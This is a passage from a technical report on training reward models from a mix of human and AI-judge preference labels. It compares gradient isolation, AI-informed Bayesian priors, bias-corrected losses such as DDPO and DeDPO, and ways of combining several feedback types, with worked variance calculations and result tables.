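The gradient from the AI loss must be blocked where the AI output takes its input from the shared layers, so that this loss cannot change them. To save computation, a team may let the reward and AI outputs share most of their layers and freeze only the reward's last layer. Suppose the shared layers compute a single feature, accuracy plus $a$ times length, and the reward equals this feature. Training on human labels sets $a$ to 0. If the AI loss can still change the shared layers, it may push $a$ to 0.2, and the reward then has the judge's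 full bias even though its own last layer never changed.

Influence can also leak back without a gradient:

- Batch normalisation rescales each feature by its average and spread over the batch, so AI-labelled examples in the batch change the features that the reward receives.
- A network that started from weights already trained on AI labels contains their influence before the cut begins.
- Choosing the stopping point or the learning rate by how well the model predicts AI labels lets those labels affect φ.

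The team can catch many of these leaks by reversing a random half of the AI labels and retraining with the same random seed. If the reward changes by more than rounding error, information from the labels is reaching it. The team can also remove the AI data entirely and compare again, to detect leaks from the AI-labelled inputs.

A team may want some of this influence when it has too few human labels to train good features. It could let the AI labels shape the shared features and then train the reward's last layer on human labels alone, so that only the human labels determine how much each feature counts. This isn't a cut, because the AI labels still affect which features are available, and training the last layer can't restore a feature that the shared layers have dropped.

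### Priors built from AI predictions

Statisticians have recently begun to use AI labels as a prior, for the same reason that medical researchers use older trials. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (O'Hagan and Ročková, 2025) describes a power prior that treats AI predictions as extra data and raises their likelihood to a small power. A related version sets the power to $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of AI predictions. In this report's notation, $\eta m$ then equals $\alpha$ for any $m$.

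Their main proposal also restores the spread that a single trained network lacks. It places a prior on the whole distribution of the data, centred on the AI system's predictions, and α again sets the prior's strength. The learner draws from the posterior using a version of the posterior bootstrap described earlier, in which the AI examples are randomly weighted so that together they count as α real examples on average. These random weights would also have little effect on a network that fits every label, so the spread could be too small.

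Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, show what discounting leaves uncorrected. For a simple average, a prior worth α labels combined with $n$ real ones shifts the estimate by

$$\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}\times\text{(the AI system's error)}.$$

With 1,000 human labels and a prior equivalent to another 1,000, half the error remains. Choi and O'Hagan correct the AI predictions before building the prior, instead of lowering α. For numerical predictions such as ratings, they replace each AI value with the human value of the same rank in a dataset that contains both. For categories, they fit a small regression to improve the AI system's probabilities.

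The first test used measurements of gene activity. A transformer network supplied the AI predictions, and the prior was given as much weight as the real data. The 90% intervals from the uncorrected prior almost never contained the true value, while those from the corrected prior contained it about 90% of the time. In a study of age and income, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value less often as the real sample grew from 250 to 1,000. This happened because the prior's weight grew with the sample, so the bias stayed the same size while the intervals narrowed.

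Their closest test to a reward model used a neural network to diagnose skin diseases. The network learned from 58 labelled patients and another 235 whose diagnoses a language model had guessed. The uncorrected prior helped only over a narrow range of strengths and raised accuracy by at most 0.015. The corrected prior helped at every strength tested, from 0.01 to 64 times the weight of the real labels, and raised accuracy by up to 0.049. Some of this gain may not come from the language model, because the correcting regression also used the patients' symptoms and could have learned from them directly.

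A reward-learning team could do the same with comparisons. It would fit a regression on the pairs that both people and the AI judge labelled, to predict the human answer from the judge's probability, the difference in length and the order of presentation. It would then use the predicted probabilities in place of the judge's answers on the remaining pairs. Unlike a single tempering weight, this regression can correct for length specifically, but only if the team thinks to include it.

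### Correcting the loss instead

Two methods from 2026 correct the training loss without modelling the bias. Let $\bar L_{\text{human}}$ and $\bar L_{\text{AI}}$ be the average losses under the two sets of labels on the pairs that both sources labelled, and let $\bar L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large}}$ be the average on a large AI-labelled set. The learner minimises

$$\bar L_{\text{human}}+\kappa\left(\bar L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large}}-\bar L_{\text{AI}}\right).$$

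At κ = 0 the loss uses only the human labels, and at κ = 1 it is fully corrected. If both sets of pairs come from the same distribution, the bracket averages to zero for any φ, whatever the judge's biases. The AI labels therefore reduce random error without biasing the reward towards the judge's preferences.

The correction is noisy because it comes from the small set. When the answers are close in reward, a human label coded as 0 or 1 has variance 1/4. The difference between the human label and the AI label has a variance of about ν, the share of pairs on which they disagree. With κ = 1 and a very large AI set, the variance of the estimated reward is therefore about 4ν times the variance from human labels alone, so full correction reduces the error only if the sources disagree on fewer than a quarter of pairs. With κ = 1 − 2ν, the ratio becomes 4ν(1 − ν), which never exceeds 1.

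In the example with 1,000 doubly labelled pairs and 20% disagreement, full correction gives an error of 0.058 on both length and accuracy, and κ = 0.57 gives 0.051 on both. The best tempering weight for length gives 0.060 on length and 0.058 on accuracy. Correction does better here because it removes the bias, but it can't match the 0.014 error on accuracy that full weight gives. A designer who knew that length was the only problem could get close to 0.014 by giving the AI source its own length weight.

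Xia and colleagues apply the fully corrected loss to Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied reward of an answer depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. Their method, DDPO, also reweights the doubly labelled pairs when those pairs came from a different model than the rest. They prove a bound on the reward lost, in which the term for the human labels shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{1/n}$. This suggests that AI labels help at any level of disagreement below 1, but the bound omits constants that matter, as the variance calculation shows.

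In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues simulated the AI judge by reversing 40% of the labels at random and then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. In another test, a small language model labelled the pairs and a larger one stood in for people; their labels matched on 62% of the pairs. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a language model, at the lower of two randomness settings.

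| Test | Before preference training | Both label sets, uncorrected | Corrected (DDPO) | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% reversed | 48% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue, 40% reversed | 44% | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 48% | 72% | 79% | 84% |

The gains over uncorrected mixing are large, but Xia and colleagues don't compare DDPO with a model trained only on the human-labelled fifth of the data. At 40% disagreement, the variance calculation predicts that those labels alone would do better than full correction, so the results don't show that the AI labels helped. Random reversals are also easy to correct. The better answer is still labelled as preferred more often than not, so the noise shrinks the reward gaps without reversing them, and lowering the rationality coefficient β for that source would address it. The weak judge is a more realistic test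 of bias.

Their second method, DIPO, corrects an estimate of how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the old one's. In a summarisation test with two language models that agreed on 78% of pairs, the win rate was 78% for uncorrected mixing, 79% for DIPO and 82% for a version that adds an estimate from the human labels. Adding that estimate is roughly equivalent to setting κ to 0.5, close to the 0.56 that the variance formula gives. Unless the penalty for moving away from the starting model is doubled too, adding the estimate also doubles the preference term relative to that penalty, which may explain part of the gain.

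Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) include the missing comparison in *DeDPO*. They trained two image generators, SD1.5 and SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images, using human labels for a quarter of the pairs and labels from a vision-language model for the rest. They scored the results with PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on 25% of pairs | 21.76 | 22.57 |
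| Human and AI labels, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| Human and AI labels, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| Human labels on all pairs | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The AI labels agreed with people about 80% of the time, a level at which full correction should help. The corrected models matched those trained entirely on human labels. On a second dataset the differences were smaller, and for SD1.5 uncorrected mixing scored slightly higher (21.69 against 21.66). Models produced all the scores, which are reported without error bars.

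A test with a worse annotator raises doubt about the cause of the gains. CLIP, an older image-and-text model, agreed with people on only about half the pairs, no better than chance. Yet on the first dataset, corrected training with CLIP's labels brought SD1.5 to 21.90, nearly the same as with the better annotator, and labels with no information can't explain that gain. In the other three combinations of dataset and generator, CLIP's labels gave no improvement over the human labels alone, as the theory predicts.

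Pham and colleagues also kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the number of AI-labelled pairs. Without correction, the score rose to 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs, then fell to 21.69 with 98,000. This pattern is expected when a biased source supplies more labels and each one keeps full weight. With correction, the score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

The corrected loss can also cause problems with flexible networks. In DeDPO, when people label a quarter of the pairs, a disagreement between the human and AI labels is equivalent to training towards a label of 4 or −3 instead of 1 or 0. For a label of 4, the loss is $\log(1+e^{\Delta})-4\Delta$, which falls without limit as the gap Δ grows. A network that can change this gap without affecting the others can therefore keep lowering the total loss by widening the gap on a single pair. Early stopping and strong regularisation reduce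 this problem. Correcting the AI labels first, with a regression whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, avoids it.

Correction therefore suits a team that can have the same judge label its human comparisons and finds that the judge's labels disagree fairly little with the human ones. Tempering doesn't need doubly labelled pairs, so it still works for sources such as old logs, where the team can't ask the original annotators for new labels.

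### Six kinds of feedback

Much less evidence exists on combining many kinds of feedback in neural reward models. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They trained a separate reward network on each kind across ten environments, mostly simulated robots and driving. They combined the six networks by averaging their rewards or by giving more weight to networks with lower uncertainty.

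In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Preliminary experiments suggested that a selected subset of the six kinds worked better than all six. The kinds also reacted differently to noise, which is a reason to give each its own weight. As noise increased, the networks trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on scores for groups of situations.

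These experiments averaged learned rewards instead of weighting likelihoods, so they don't test tempering. Weighting by uncertainty also wouldn't catch a consistent bias. Metz and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much a group of models trained on the same feedback disagreed. If every demonstration shares a bias, the models will agree and the biased source will get a high weight.

Their results also give a reason to test both the agent and the reward. The correlation between a learned reward and the true one was only weakly related to how well the agent performed. In a simulated humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward, while in another task the reverse happened.

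The number of training runs needed to choose a separate weight for each source grows quickly with the number of sources. With one trusted kind of feedback and five suspect ones, trying every combination of seven possible weights for the suspect kinds would take 16,807 runs. Trying every combination of including or excluding them would take 32, and the team could then adjust the weights of the kinds it kept one at a time.
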